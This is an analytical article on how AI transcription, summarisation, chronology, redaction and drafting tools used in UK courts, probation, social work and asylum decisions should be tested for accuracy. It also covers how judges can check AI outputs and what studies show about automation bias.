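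The announcement gives no sample size, list of courts or pass mark. It also does not specify whether a person will correct the AI's transcripts before HMCTS scores them, which could decide the result. The contractors' standard applies to finished transcripts, so a fair test would compare their transcripts with AI drafts that someone has corrected, and would include the cost of correction. HMCTS should also check both versions against the audio, because comparing them only with each other would count the contractor's mistakes as the AI's.

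Brett Dixon, vice-president of the Law Society, welcomed the study but wanted it to assess fairness, confidentiality and staff training as well as accuracy. He also asked for courts to keep the audio so that people could check the transcripts, New Law Journal reported.

No results appear to be public yet, and the timetable is getting tight. The current contracts run until June 2027, and from spring 2027 victims will be able to get free transcripts of the judge's sentencing remarks in their Crown Court cases. The Law Gazette reported that when the study began, the ministry had not decided who else might get free AI transcripts, a question of interest to AI developers.

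Justice Transcribe has moved faster in probation. After a pilot in 2025, the ministry gave it to all probation officers in February and March 2026. It could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year, Scottish Legal News reported in October, citing the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*. The ministry was still exploring its use in courts. Success in probation is only weak evidence that the tool would work in trials, because an officer usually records a conversation with one person and can correct the notes the same day, while a trial may have several defendants, a dozen witnesses and barristers who interrupt each other.

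MPs disagree about how accurate a transcript needs to be. In the Commons debate, the justice minister Jake Richards said it was "paramount that court transcripts are perfect". Steve Barclay, a former minister, warned against letting the perfect become the enemy of the good. Contractors also make mistakes, and they can be expensive. One quoted a rape victim £7,500 for the transcript of a trial she had not attended. She might reasonably prefer a free transcript with some mistakes to none, provided it carried a clear warning, but the Court of Appeal would need a more accurate one. Richards also said that current technology could not safely automate anonymisation, so even a flawless AI transcript would need human work before release.

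In September 2026 Judge Nicholas Rimmer, sitting at Southwark, let all six barristers in a trial record the proceedings instead of taking notes by hand. He said the only reason was that the Crown Court, unlike courts in Australia, did not offer reliable daily transcripts. The barristers may transcribe the recording offline on the device or upload it to Plaud.ai, a commercial service. They must not let it be used to train large language models, and must delete it as soon as practicable after the trial. These conditions, described in *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings* (Rose, 2026), protect confidentiality but do not include an accuracy test. If two barristers' transcripts of an answer differ, they will have to be checked against the court's own recording.

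### Accents, interpreters and poor audio

Ireland's courts have published more about accuracy. The Courts Service tested a €170,000 system, the DAR AI Assistant, on recordings from courthouses around the country, partly because of concern about strong accents and local expressions. Staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors. The service gave the word error rate as 2.2% (TheStory.ie, *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system*, 2026), although 585 errors in 30,000 words is just under 2%. At 2.2%, an hour of evidence would contain about 198 errors, more than four times as many as the Crown Court contracts appear to allow.

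Poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents. The service has a separate project to improve courtroom sound, and may also give the software dictionaries of local terms. It is now moving the system to a small live pilot. Judges and staff will use the system to find passages in long recordings, and must check the text against the original audio. This is a sensible use for a transcript with a 2% error rate, because a wrong word may delay the search but will not enter the official record.

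Harrington describes a recent study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, in which the error rate for one speaker who mumbled was 30%. That would mean 2,700 errors in an hour. If ten witnesses spoke for equally long, and the error rate was 2% for nine of them and 30% for the tenth, the average would be only 4.8%, although the transcript of the tenth witness's evidence would be close to useless.

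Accents still affect accuracy, although they mattered less than audio quality in Ireland. Harrington found that features of West Yorkshire speech often led to mistakes, such as "moody" for "muddy". Other research generally finds that the tools perform worse for children, ethnic minorities and people with accents. Overlapping speech can disappear from a transcript, even when a listener would easily understand it. Harrington's evidence gives no error rates for accents or overlapping speech, and much of it concerns police interviews, so courts need their own measurements. They could start with cross-examination, where people often talk over each other and the exact words matter.

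*Justice is being lost in translation* (Gould, 2025) reports that researchers at the University of Surrey have built a transcription system specifically for UK Supreme Court hearings. That court hears legal argument, not witnesses, so good results there would not show how well the system would transcribe a frightened teenage witness in the Crown Court.

Interpreted evidence is also harder to transcribe accurately. In published evidence to the Lords, a witness said that companies have less commercial reason to train technology on less-used languages and less material to train it with. Dialects and regional accents make the task harder. A transcript of an English hearing usually records only the interpreter's English, so the software has to recognise the other language and leave it out. If the interpreter mistranslates an answer, even a transcript with a word error rate of zero will contain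 the mistake, and a second interpreter can find it only if the court has kept the audio. HMCTS does not appear to have published an error rate for interpreted evidence, although asylum appeals routinely use interpreters.

Human correction of AI transcripts is less reliable than it may seem. In a York experiment, the software wrote "Yeah I know" when the speaker had said "But yeah, no", and only 40% of participants corrected it. This was a single error, so 40% is not a general detection rate. But Harrington convincingly attributes the result to priming, in which people who have read a transcript expect to hear its words in the recording. She recommends using checkers who have not seen a suggested transcript. A judge who doubts one line of an AI transcript could therefore ask someone who has not seen it to transcribe that passage, instead of replaying the recording with the text on the screen.

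### Social workers' transcripts in family cases

The position statement does not apply to council social workers, but their transcripts can reach a judge as evidence. According to a lecture published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), court documents in family cases often contain AI-generated content, partly because social workers use transcription tools.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, found AI transcription tools in use in 85 local authorities, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its study, published in February 2026, drew on 39 social workers in 17 authorities. Many were enthusiastic about the time they saved, but the institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch" (Local Government Lawyer, *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*). Imogen Parker of the institute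 thinks the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly (Parker, 2026, in *Scribe and prejudice?*).

The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers take full responsibility for the results of transcription tools but differ widely in how reliable they consider them. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that they could also face professional or legal consequences for mistakes.

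In one case from the institute's research, an AI-generated summary wrongly stated that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts. The study does not establish how often this happens, but even one such error could be very damaging in a care case. Before making a care order, a court must find that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm, and a parent's suicidal thoughts could form part of the evidence of such harm.

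Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the charity JUSTICE, warned in September 2026 that some tools use large language models to fill gaps left by poor audio or long silences. This makes plausible text more likely, but also inventions. Hilborne (2026) reported in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* that some tools also delete the audio within 30 days as standard.

Suppose a social worker visits a mother in March and the transcription tool inserts a remark about suicide that she never made. The social worker misses the error and saves the note, and the tool deletes the audio in April. In June the council applies for a care order and quotes the note in its evidence. The mother denies making the remark, but the court cannot check the recording. It must weigh her denial against the note and whatever the social worker remembers three months later.

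The main precaution in the judges' guidance is to read the underlying documents. That would not expose this error, because the error is in the underlying document. An approved chronology tool could copy the remark exactly, cite the correct page, and pass its own accuracy test.

Conversely, Lefley warns that a parent who did make the remark could deny it, knowing that no recording exists. Keeping the audio would help in both situations, and the police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress the importance of keeping it when AI transcribes material for criminal cases. Lefley thinks it unrealistic to expect suppliers to change their products themselves. JUSTICE wants judges, lawyers, social workers, regulators and affected families to agree standards that take account of storage costs and limits on keeping personal data. Councils could reduce storage costs and hold less personal data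 by keeping recordings only where they expect court proceedings, but social workers often cannot tell on a first visit which families will end up in court.

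## Testing of tools that summarise, order, redact and draft documents

Two good lawyers would summarise the same bundle differently, so testers have to agree what a summary should contain before they can count its mistakes. Chronologies, redacted judgments and drafts raise the same problem to varying degrees, whereas testers can compare a transcript with its recording word by word.

### How summaries go wrong

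A summarising tool takes one or more documents and an instruction about length and content, and usually produces a page or two of prose. For example, the document might be a 50-page transcript of an asylum interview. The applicant says that police detained him in 2021 and again in 2023, that they beat him the second time, and that he cannot remember which month they released him.

If the tool writes that police detained him three times, it has invented a fact. If it mentions only the detention in 2021, it has left out a fact. It could also report every important fact accurately but make him seem less believable, by opening with his failure to remember the month and leaving the beating to the last line.

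Testers measure invented statements by splitting the summary into separate statements and checking each one against the transcript. If the transcript supports 19 of 20 statements, the summary scores 95% for support. Testers measure omissions by asking two lawyers who have not seen the summary to list the facts it should contain. If they list 25 and the summary includes 20, it scores 80% for coverage. Testers need both scores because a summary of one true sentence would score 100% for support but almost nothing for coverage.

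Omissions are the hardest mistakes for a reader to detect. If a summary of a 50-page transcript invents a third detention, a reader who doubts it can search the transcript. But a reader whose summary covers only 2021 has no reason to suspect that anything is missing, and would have to read all 50 pages to find out. Linking each statement to its source page makes inventions much quicker to find, but it doesn't expose omissions because a missing fact has no link.

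A summary's emphasis is difficult to measure by counting, but testers could give some judges the summary and others the full transcript, and compare how the two groups rank the main issues. Where a case has two sides, testers could also load the same documents in reverse order. If the tool then puts the other party's account first, the order of the files is influencing the summary.

Developers often use an automatic score called ROUGE, which counts the words or phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. It is inexpensive to run but a poor guide to legal accuracy. "Police detained him in 2021 but not in 2023" and "Police detained him in 2023 but not in 2021" contain exactly the same words, so the simplest version of ROUGE scores them as a perfect match. A second language model can check summaries more intelligently, but it may miss the same things as the model that wrote them,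 so lawyers should mark a sample themselves.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

As far as is known, the courts have published no figures of this kind for their own summarising tools, but the Home Office has released some for a similar tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, which summarises interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights group that wants the tool suspended, identifies the model as GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model in 2024 and has since replaced it with much stronger ones.

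The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilot phases of an AI tool in 2024. Sixty decision-makers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and 15 others worked without it in each phase. Participants logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those using it reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

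The evidence on accuracy is more limited. The Home Office did not publish separate figures for inaccurate and incomplete summaries among the 9% that specialists withdrew. It reviewed a sample of the eventual decisions, without giving the sample's size, and found similar quality in both groups, but the specialists had already removed the worst summaries.

Of the 26 users who answered the survey after the first phase, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% felt that it contained the right amount of information. The designers had left out page references to keep the pilot simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result.

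All asylum caseworkers have had the Home Office's AI tool for summarising interviews since April 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on freedom of information replies, reports that specialists have since checked 203 of the tool's summaries, passing 139 and failing 45. The results for the other 19 are unexplained. The failure rate was at least 22%, and would be 32% if all 19 had failed.

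Even 22% is more than double the pilot's 9%, although the Home Office may have used different standards. Specialists also disagreed with each other. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or raised concerns, and 30 of them failed. If all 56 came from the original 203, the confirmed failure rate was about 15%.

A more serious weakness of the marking form is that a low relevance score cannot fail a summary, even though relevance covers whether the summary left out the most important facts. A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. Specialists might judge a summary not useful because of a major omission, but one that left out the 2023 detention could easily seem useful and consistent, and pass.

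The Open Rights Group puts the share of summaries checked between April and July at 0.3%. This is probably an estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth reaches the same figure by assuming one summary for each of roughly 17,500 cases a month. On that assumption, a 22% failure rate would mean about 15,000 poor summaries in four months. Caseworkers sent only seven reports to the problem-reporting inbox in a four-month period, which suggests that user complaints are a very weak test of accuracy.

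The Home Office also piloted a search tool that finds and summarises its policy notes on asylum seekers' home countries. Fifty decision-makers used it between October and December 2024, saving an average of 37 minutes a case. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the notes accurately. These figures record users' opinions and do not measure how often the answers were wrong.

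All three sets of results concern officials, but they also matter to the courts. A person whose claim the Home Office refuses can appeal to the immigration tribunal, where the judge may use a different AI tool to summarise the same interview.

### Summaries in the courts

Family Law reported that HMCTS had piloted summarisation by September 2025 to help judges process cases, but did not give the number of judges, the length of the pilot or any results. HMCTS's *Why we're using AI* (April 2026) still listed case summarisation among the uses HMCTS was exploring. Individual judges have also used the tools available to them. Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling* reported that a tax judge disclosed in 2025 that he had used Copilot Chat for this purpose.

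Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, has suggested a narrower use, according to Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026). Courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements when making case management decisions. These decisions include how long a trial will need and which witnesses must attend. It should be easier to test whether these summaries include the necessary facts, because there are fewer of them and they are more predictable. They might include whether the witness needs an interpreter, when the witness is available and which parts of their account the other side disputes. A summary that left out the need for an interpreter could waste a day of court time, and one that left out a dispute could lead the court to excuse a witness whom the defence needed to question.

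The government has been piloting AI in the magistrates' courts with legal advisers, the lawyers who assist magistrates, and with district judges, who are professional judges. The pilot covers transcribing material and summarising their judgments, according to Lammy's February 2026 speech, *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*. Lammy did not give the number of courts or users, the pilot's duration or any results.

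A judge who uses a tool to summarise their own judgment knows what it should contain, so they are much more likely to notice an omission than when summarising an unfamiliar bundle. Errors can still be serious. A summary of a sentencing decision might state the final sentence correctly but leave out the reduction for a guilty plea, and a defendant considering an appeal needs to know whether the judge allowed one. Testers could list the findings, orders and reasons in each judgment and count how many appear in the summary.

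### Chronologies and lists of issues

Chronology software turns a bundle into a list of dates, events and source pages. Like a summary, the list can miss events, but it can also misdate or duplicate them. The software may record the date of a doctor's letter as the date of the injury it describes. It may also list one assault three times because a police report, a school note and a hospital record describe it in different words, which makes a single incident look like a pattern.

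Asylum cases add the problem of foreign calendars. An Iranian applicant might say that police arrested him in the month of Mehr 1401, which ran from late September to late October 2022. If the software converts the year wrongly, his account will seem to conflict with a hospital record from that autumn, although he has been consistent.

Recall and precision cover most of these mistakes. Recall is the share of relevant events that the chronology lists correctly, and precision is the share of its entries that are correct. Suppose a bundle contains 60 relevant events and the software produces 66 entries, of which 54 are correct, six have the wrong date and six are duplicates. Recall is 54 out of 60, or 90%, and precision is 54 out of 66, or 82%. Testers should also report wrong dates separately, since they can damage a case more than duplicates, which a judge can usually spot.

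There is little public evidence on judges' use of Copilot for this work. In its July 2025 action plan, the Ministry of Justice reported that judges had successfully trialled Copilot for "everyday administrative tasks", but it mentioned bundle summaries and chronologies only as tasks that AI could help with. The ministry did not state how many judges took part, how long the trial lasted or how it defined success. Even if Copilot worked well for emails, that would be weak evidence that it can produce good chronologies.

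Training materials for immigration judges now encourage them to use Copilot to index the parties' evidence, summarise bundles, create timelines and list the disputed issues, which it can then insert into a decision template, according to Eastern Eye. Lord Justice Dingemans, the Senior President of Tribunals, said in a training video that this work "comes pre-done", so that judges arrive at hearings better prepared.

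The list of issues may need more testing than the timeline. If Copilot fails to list the applicant's fear of his own family as an issue, the template will have no heading for it, and the judge could write a decision that looks complete but never deals with it. Testers could run the tool on closed appeals and compare its lists with the issues the judges eventually decided. They should include appeals that succeeded because the first judge had overlooked something, since the original decisions in those cases are incomplete.

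Judges may also ask Copilot to check a draft decision for omissions. This use is promising and easy to test. Testers can take closed decisions, delete the discussion of one issue from each and count how often the tool flags the omission. But Eastern Eye describes the check as comparing the decision with "evidence and submission summaries". If those summaries are AI-generated and omit the fear of family, the check will miss it too. The tool should therefore compare the decision with the original documents.

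HMCTS told the paper that its tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate and does not contribute to analysing or balancing evidence. HMCTS was probably describing the chamber's transcription tool, which is separate from Copilot, so its statement does not establish how accurate Copilot's timelines and lists are.

### Redaction and anonymisation

A redaction tool marks or removes the details that could identify someone in a judgment or other document. The main measure is again recall, which here means the share of identifying details that the tool removes. Even a tool with 99% recall can leave someone identifiable, because a single missed name can be enough and a long judgment gives the tool many chances to miss one.

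Suppose a judgment mentions identifying details 40 times, and a redaction tool has a 99% chance of removing each one, independently of the others. The chance that it removes all 40 is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. About one such judgment in three would still contain at least one identifying detail.

| Recall on each mention | Judgments that still reveal something (40 independent mentions) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 87% |
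| 99% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 4% |
| 99.99% | 0.4% |

Redaction software's errors are not independent. Software that recognises "Mr Haddad" as a name will probably remove it everywhere, but it may miss an unusual nickname every time. Suppose each judgment contains 40 identifying mentions and the software has 99% recall, meaning it removes 99% of them. If the errors were independent, about 33 judgments in 100 would still reveal something. If all the mentions in a judgment were always removed or missed together, only one judgment in 100 would reveal anything, but it would reveal everything. The true figure will usually lie between these two. A court should therefore ask for the share of documents with no identifying detail left, as well as recall.

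Counting names also misses combinations of details that identify somebody only when read together. Testers can check for these by giving the redacted judgment to somebody with internet access and a few hours, and asking them to identify the people in it. Data protection specialists call this a motivated intruder test. Testers should also try to copy the text from the finished file, because a black box drawn over a name in a PDF can leave the name underneath.

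Redacting too much is also a problem. Precision, the share of removals that were necessary, falls if the tool deletes every place name. In an asylum appeal, the judge may have to decide whether the applicant could live safely in another city. A published decision with all the cities removed would protect the applicant but be of little use to lawyers in other cases.

The judiciary plans to publish all decisions of the First-tier Tribunal's immigration and asylum chamber, according to EIN's *Lady Chief Justice says plans under way to publish all First-tier Tribunal*. Redacting that many decisions by hand would take a lot of time, which makes automated redaction attractive. But if nobody corrected its errors, a tool with 99% recall could leave an identifying detail in about 3,300 of every 10,000 decisions like the one in the example, and an appellant's name might reach the government he had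 fled.

Family Law reported in September 2025 that HMCTS had piloted tools to help anonymise judgments and other documents. HMCTS does not appear to have published who used the tools, how long the pilot lasted or its results, including any recall figure. In February 2026, Lammy announced plans to expand the use of AI to anonymise court documents, according to Irish Legal News's *England: AI-driven overhaul of courts to speed up justice*.

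The only reported finding on the redaction tool's quality is Birss's remark that some judges had found it good at identifying combinations of details that could together reveal someone's identity. This is encouraging, because people often overlook such combinations, but it is an impression and does not show how many the tool missed. HMCTS could measure this by having two people redact the same judgments without seeing the tool's suggestions, then comparing the results.

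### Notes, decisions and plain language

A drafting tool may turn a transcript, a judge's dictation or a finished order into notes of a hearing, a structured decision or a simpler version of the original. The typical failure is a small change of meaning that makes the text read better.

Some immigration judges use AI to help formulate notes and write remarks, Lammy said in his February speech. The tool turns what people say at hearings into structured case notes and hearing documents, according to the Justice AI Unit's *Our Work*. It therefore both transcribes and drafts, but the word error rate measures only the transcription. If a witness says "I went back in, I think, May", a perfect transcript will include "I think", but the note might read "Returned in May". If a hospital record later shows that he returned in June, the note makes him look unreliable, even though he had said he was unsure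 of the month.

HMCTS does not appear to have published how many judges took part in its 12-week pilot in the chamber, or how often AI-drafted notes change the meaning of the evidence. Testers could measure changes in meaning by marking every qualification, such as "I think" or "about", in a sample of transcripts and counting how many remain in the notes. For dictated decisions, they could look for findings or reasons that the judge did not dictate.

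The Ministry of Justice is also piloting a tool for pre-sentence reports, which probation staff write to help judges and magistrates choose a sentence. The tool drafts notes of the interview with the offender, and a practitioner reviews them. On its progress page, the ministry says the pilot will assess efficiency, the consistency and quality of reports, and whether they lead to better-informed sentencing. It does not list errors in the notes as a separate measure, but it should, because a more polished report can still contain a remark the offender never made.

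Plain-language drafting is easier to check because the original is usually short. Suppose an order states, "Unless the defendant files and serves a defence by 4pm on 12 March, the claimant may request judgment." A tool might rewrite this as "You should send us your defence by 12 March." The new sentence is friendlier but omits the time, the duty to send a copy to the claimant and the warning that the claimant may request judgment. "Should" also makes the deadline sound optional.

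Readability formulas would give the rewrite a good score because they measure the length of words and sentences. In a better test, a lawyer lists each duty, deadline and consequence in the order and checks that the rewrite includes them all. People without legal training then read only the rewrite and answer questions about what they must do and by when. The Ministry of Justice has also suggested AI for "age-appropriate drafting", which could include a letter telling a ten-year-old why she will live with her grandmother. For such a letter, the court would also need someone experienced with children to judge the tone.

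### Time saved and accuracy

Most of the published figures on AI in the justice system measure time. The Ministry of Justice says that AI assistants save its staff about 30 minutes a day on average. In its early probation pilots, AI halved note-taking time and officers gave the tool 4.5 out of 5 for satisfaction. Lammy credited Justice Transcribe with saving more than 25,000 hours over 150,000 probation meetings, or about ten minutes a meeting. None of these figures concerns judges or measures whether the tools leave out important facts.

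A large time saving can be a sign that users are not reading the source documents in full. Ministers say that the Home Office's tool saves 23 minutes per transcript and that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. This goes slightly too far, since people read faster when they already know what a document is about, and users did describe the summary as a refresher. But a third of the reading time is a lot to save through familiarity alone, so some caseworkers were probably skimming. The figure may also be inexact, because caseworkers reported their own times.

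The saving also depends on whose time officials count. The caseworkers' 23 minutes do not appear to include the time specialists spent checking each summary. A court pilot should time the whole job, from opening the bundle to signing the decision, and count the time of everyone who checks or corrects the tool's work.

The ministry's action plan promised to judge pilots on clear metrics, such as accuracy, user satisfaction, cost-benefit and time savings. It could judge the planned Crown Court assistants the same way. In June 2026 developers had yet to build them, and the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, was already calling for a thorough evaluation, according to New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays*. Because no supplier yet had a product to defend, the ministry could choose the test bundles, define what counts as a serious omission and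 publish a pass mark.

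## The judge's duty to check every output

Even careful testing will miss some errors, and the position statement relies on judges to catch them. According to the text Rose quotes, the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable".

The verbs "review", "verify" and "approve" appear to describe different steps. A judge reviews a summary by reading it critically, verifies it by comparing it with the documents, which takes longest, and approves it by deciding to use it. A judge who reads a summary, finds it plausible and relies on it has skipped verification.

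The press reports mention no exception for low-risk tasks or for tools that did well in testing. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion gives American lawyers more latitude. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task, and they can check less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. But Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers lack the evidence to use that latitude properly, because nobody has measured how often most tools fail at particular legal tasks. English judges will probably vary their effort too, since few people check a reworded paragraph as carefully as a summary of medical evidence. Without published error rates, judges will have to guess where a tool is weakest.

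Judges are used to personal responsibility. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on three focus groups held in 2025 with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. One participant said that judges "have to check everything that goes out in their name".

A judge therefore cannot blame a supplier for a wrong date in a judgment. But people generally cannot sue judges over their decisions, so the usual remedy for a serious error is an appeal, which depends on somebody noticing the error. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026), by a Canadian lawyer, describes a March 2026 newspaper report that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a judgment that cited invented cases. Anyone can discover an invented case by searching for it, but an omission can be harder to notice, because a fact that a summary left out and the judge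 never saw may not appear in the judgment at all.

### Reading the underlying documents

Besides checking the output, judges have to read the underlying documents every time. AI can help with a case but "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence", according to the October 2025 guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary.

It is not obvious how much reading this requires. In a large commercial case, the bundle may run to tens of thousands of pages, and the judge normally works from a reading list and the pages the lawyers refer to at the hearing. One judge in the focus groups said that in some cases no human being could realistically take in all the material. If the guidance required judges to read every page, they would have to read more with AI than without it.

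A more workable interpretation is that judges must read everything they would have read without the tool, including every document on which the decision depends. This works well when lawyers on both sides point to the important pages, but less well when a litigant without a lawyer files 600 pages and does not realise that the most useful one is a letter near the end. The judge might be tempted to rely on a summary in such a case, but an omission would also do the most damage there.

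### How to check a summary

In an invented case, a landlord asks the County Court to evict a tenant for rent arrears. The tenant replies that the flat is damp and the landlord owes her compensation, which would reduce the arrears. An approved tool summarises the 220-page bundle in one page, with page references.

The judge starts by tracing each statement to its source. The summary states that the tenant has paid nothing since January and cites page 61, where the rent account shows no payments from January to March. A judge who checked only that page would miss the £400 payment recorded for April on page 62. The summary also states that a surveyor blamed the damp on the tenant. The reference is correct, but the surveyor's report says only that drying clothes indoors "may have contributed".

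Judges should also check statements about the law. Confirming that a case exists is not enough, because the tool may have misdescribed it. One judge in the focus groups asked an AI system about a familiar area of law and immediately saw that it had found the right case but given the opposite answer to the court's. Mr Justice Mellor, a High Court judge, similarly said that litigants' AI-generated documents can look very convincing until a reader who knows the area notices the invented cases (Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*). A judge who is new to housing law is less likely to notice such mistakes and should read the relevant passage of each judgment.

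Omissions are harder to check for. A judge who first notes the disputed issues in the landlord's claim and the tenant's defence will notice if the summary leaves one out. Those documents are independent of the summary, and each party had every reason to include their best points. For example, the defence states that the tenant reported the damp four times, while the summary mentions one report. Williams argues that the only way to find omissions is to redo the work, which is true for a judge who has only the summary.

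Missing evidence is harder to find than a missing issue. A council inspector's letter on page 174 of the bundle might support the tenant even though neither side mentions it, and only someone who reads the bundle will find it. A spot check can at least show whether the summary is generally reliable. If the summary leaves out 10% of the important facts, a judge who picks ten important facts at random from the documents has a 65% chance of finding at least one omission. That would be a good reason to stop using the summary, but the judge would still not know what else was missing.

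Finally, the judge compares the treatment of the two sides. The summary might contain three paragraphs on the arrears and only one sentence on the damp, or use "explains" for the landlord and "claims" for the tenant. The judge can ask whether each party's lawyer would accept the account of their client's case as fair. If the judge finds a serious fault at any stage, correcting that one sentence is not enough, because the same weakness may have affected others.

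### How many errors remain after checking

This calculation uses hypothetical figures. If a summary has 50 statements and 2% are wrong, it contains one error on average, and a thousand summaries contain about 1,000. If judges catch 80% of them, about 200 remain. Assuming the errors occur independently, those 200 would be spread over about 180 summaries, so nearly one in five would still contain an error after a judge had approved it.

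The number of errors that remain depends on the judges as much as on the tool. The table shows how many remain in 1,000 summaries of 50 statements each.

| Statements that are wrong | Judges catch 50% | Judges catch 80% | Judges catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 200 | 50 |
| 1% | 250 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.5% | 125 | 50 | About 13 |

An update that halves a tool's error rate from 2% to 1% should also halve the number of errors that judges miss, from 200 to 100. But if judges check less carefully because the tool is better, and catch only half of its errors, they would miss 250, more than with the old tool. Many of these errors would be harmless, but the calculation counts only wrong statements and leaves out omissions.

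### When a clerk or assistant uses the tool

A judge remains responsible for an AI output even if somebody else produced it. The guidance tells judges to discuss AI use with their clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other staff, to make sure that staff use the tools appropriately and reduce the risks. The position statement goes further and requires the judge to personally verify any output used in judicial work. A clerk can check a chronology first, but the judge must still check it.

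The judge has to know that AI was involved to follow the rule. A note prepared by a judicial assistant looks much the same whether the assistant wrote it or edited a draft from Copilot. Staff could state at the top of each document which tool they used, which files they gave it and what they have already checked.

A second check is useful only if the judge actually carries it out. If a clerk catches 80% of the 1,000 errors in the 1,000 illustrative summaries, and the judge independently catches 80% of the rest, 40 errors remain. If the judge assumes that the clerk caught everything, 200 remain. Even when the judge does check, more than 40 will remain if both people tend to miss the same kinds of error, as they probably will.

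Some Supreme Court justices already treat their human assistants' work the way the rule requires. One told the focus groups that a judicial assistant might produce a chronology, but the justice would go to the individual documents when writing the judgment. But the Supreme Court decides relatively few cases, and a district judge with a full list each day has much less time for this.

Most magistrates are not lawyers and rely on a legal adviser for the law. If the adviser uses AI to help draft the magistrates' reasons, the magistrates can check that the draft reflects what they decided and which witnesses they believed, but they cannot easily verify its account of the law. The adviser will have to do that, even though the magistrates are responsible for the decision.

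### Evidence on how well people check AI

No published experiment appears to measure how often judges in England and Wales miss errors in AI output. The closest evidence comes from law students and from judges abroad.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the creditor asks for judgment because the defendant has not responded. Court staff must check that the creditor's papers meet legal requirements, such as proof of the last payment date. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without an AI assistant. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The assistant recommended whether to treat each of seven requirements as satisfied and quoted the evidence, with a link to the page.

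Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, from a baseline of about 88%. They were also 26% faster, saving about 13 seconds on each requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly. This automation bias persisted even though the designers had added the quotations to reduce it. The gains from correct recommendations were larger than these losses.

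Results were worse than average on some requirements. One was to show an unbroken chain of ownership as companies sold the debt to each other, which takes more reasoning to check than finding a date. Six of the reviews involved a defect in that chain, and both groups detected only half of them. Six reviews are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that a tool may help people find facts without helping them notice that an argument is flawed. The task was also simpler than most judging. Each question had a yes or no answer and the files averaged about 55 pages, so the results provide little evidence about whether a judge would notice a slanted summary of a contested trial.

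In an earlier experiment, which Worledge and colleagues describe, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or the complaints themselves with important passages highlighted by AI. Highlighting cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone did not improve speed or quality.

In the largest study of judges, *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, an assistant linked to Pakistani statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT with only a general course on law and technology, and 182 took the general course without the tool. A district with the median level of exposure to judges who had both the tool and the specific training resolved 1,848 more cases a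 year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly.

The stable appeal rate is encouraging, but it does not measure automation bias because parties don't appeal against errors that nobody has noticed. The training results are more directly useful. In the specific course, judges spent six 90-minute sessions practising how to check the tool's answers against their sources. Judges who took it used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who had only the general course. They used it less for open-ended legal questions, where answers take a lot of work to verify, and more for tasks such as improving text. Training can therefore change which tasks judges give to a tool, and this may matter more than urging them to be careful with every task.

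People also seem to check more after a tool has misled them. In a survey of Indian law students reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had encountered invented citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. These self-ratings were taken at a single point in time, and careful students may simply find more invented citations. If experience is the cause, though, judges will become less careful as tools improve and make fewer errors. That strengthens the case for training judges on realistic errors.

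Judges can be biased despite their legal experience. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and automated assessments, lists studies that found anchoring and confirmation bias among judges and jurors. Anchoring means staying too close to the first figure or view encountered, and confirmation bias means favouring evidence that supports an existing belief. A judge who reads an AI summary first could be vulnerable to both. One judge in the focus groups saw a possible advantage in using AI to search documents, because the tool has no information about the answer the judge expects. This is true only if the judge's question does not reveal that answer.

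### Whether checking cancels the saving

The main objection to the rule is that it removes the reason for using AI. A summary gives judges more to read if they still read all the documents, and skipping the documents removes the main safeguard against omissions. Williams calls a version of this problem the "verification-value paradox", in which the effort of checking an output leaves little or no net benefit.

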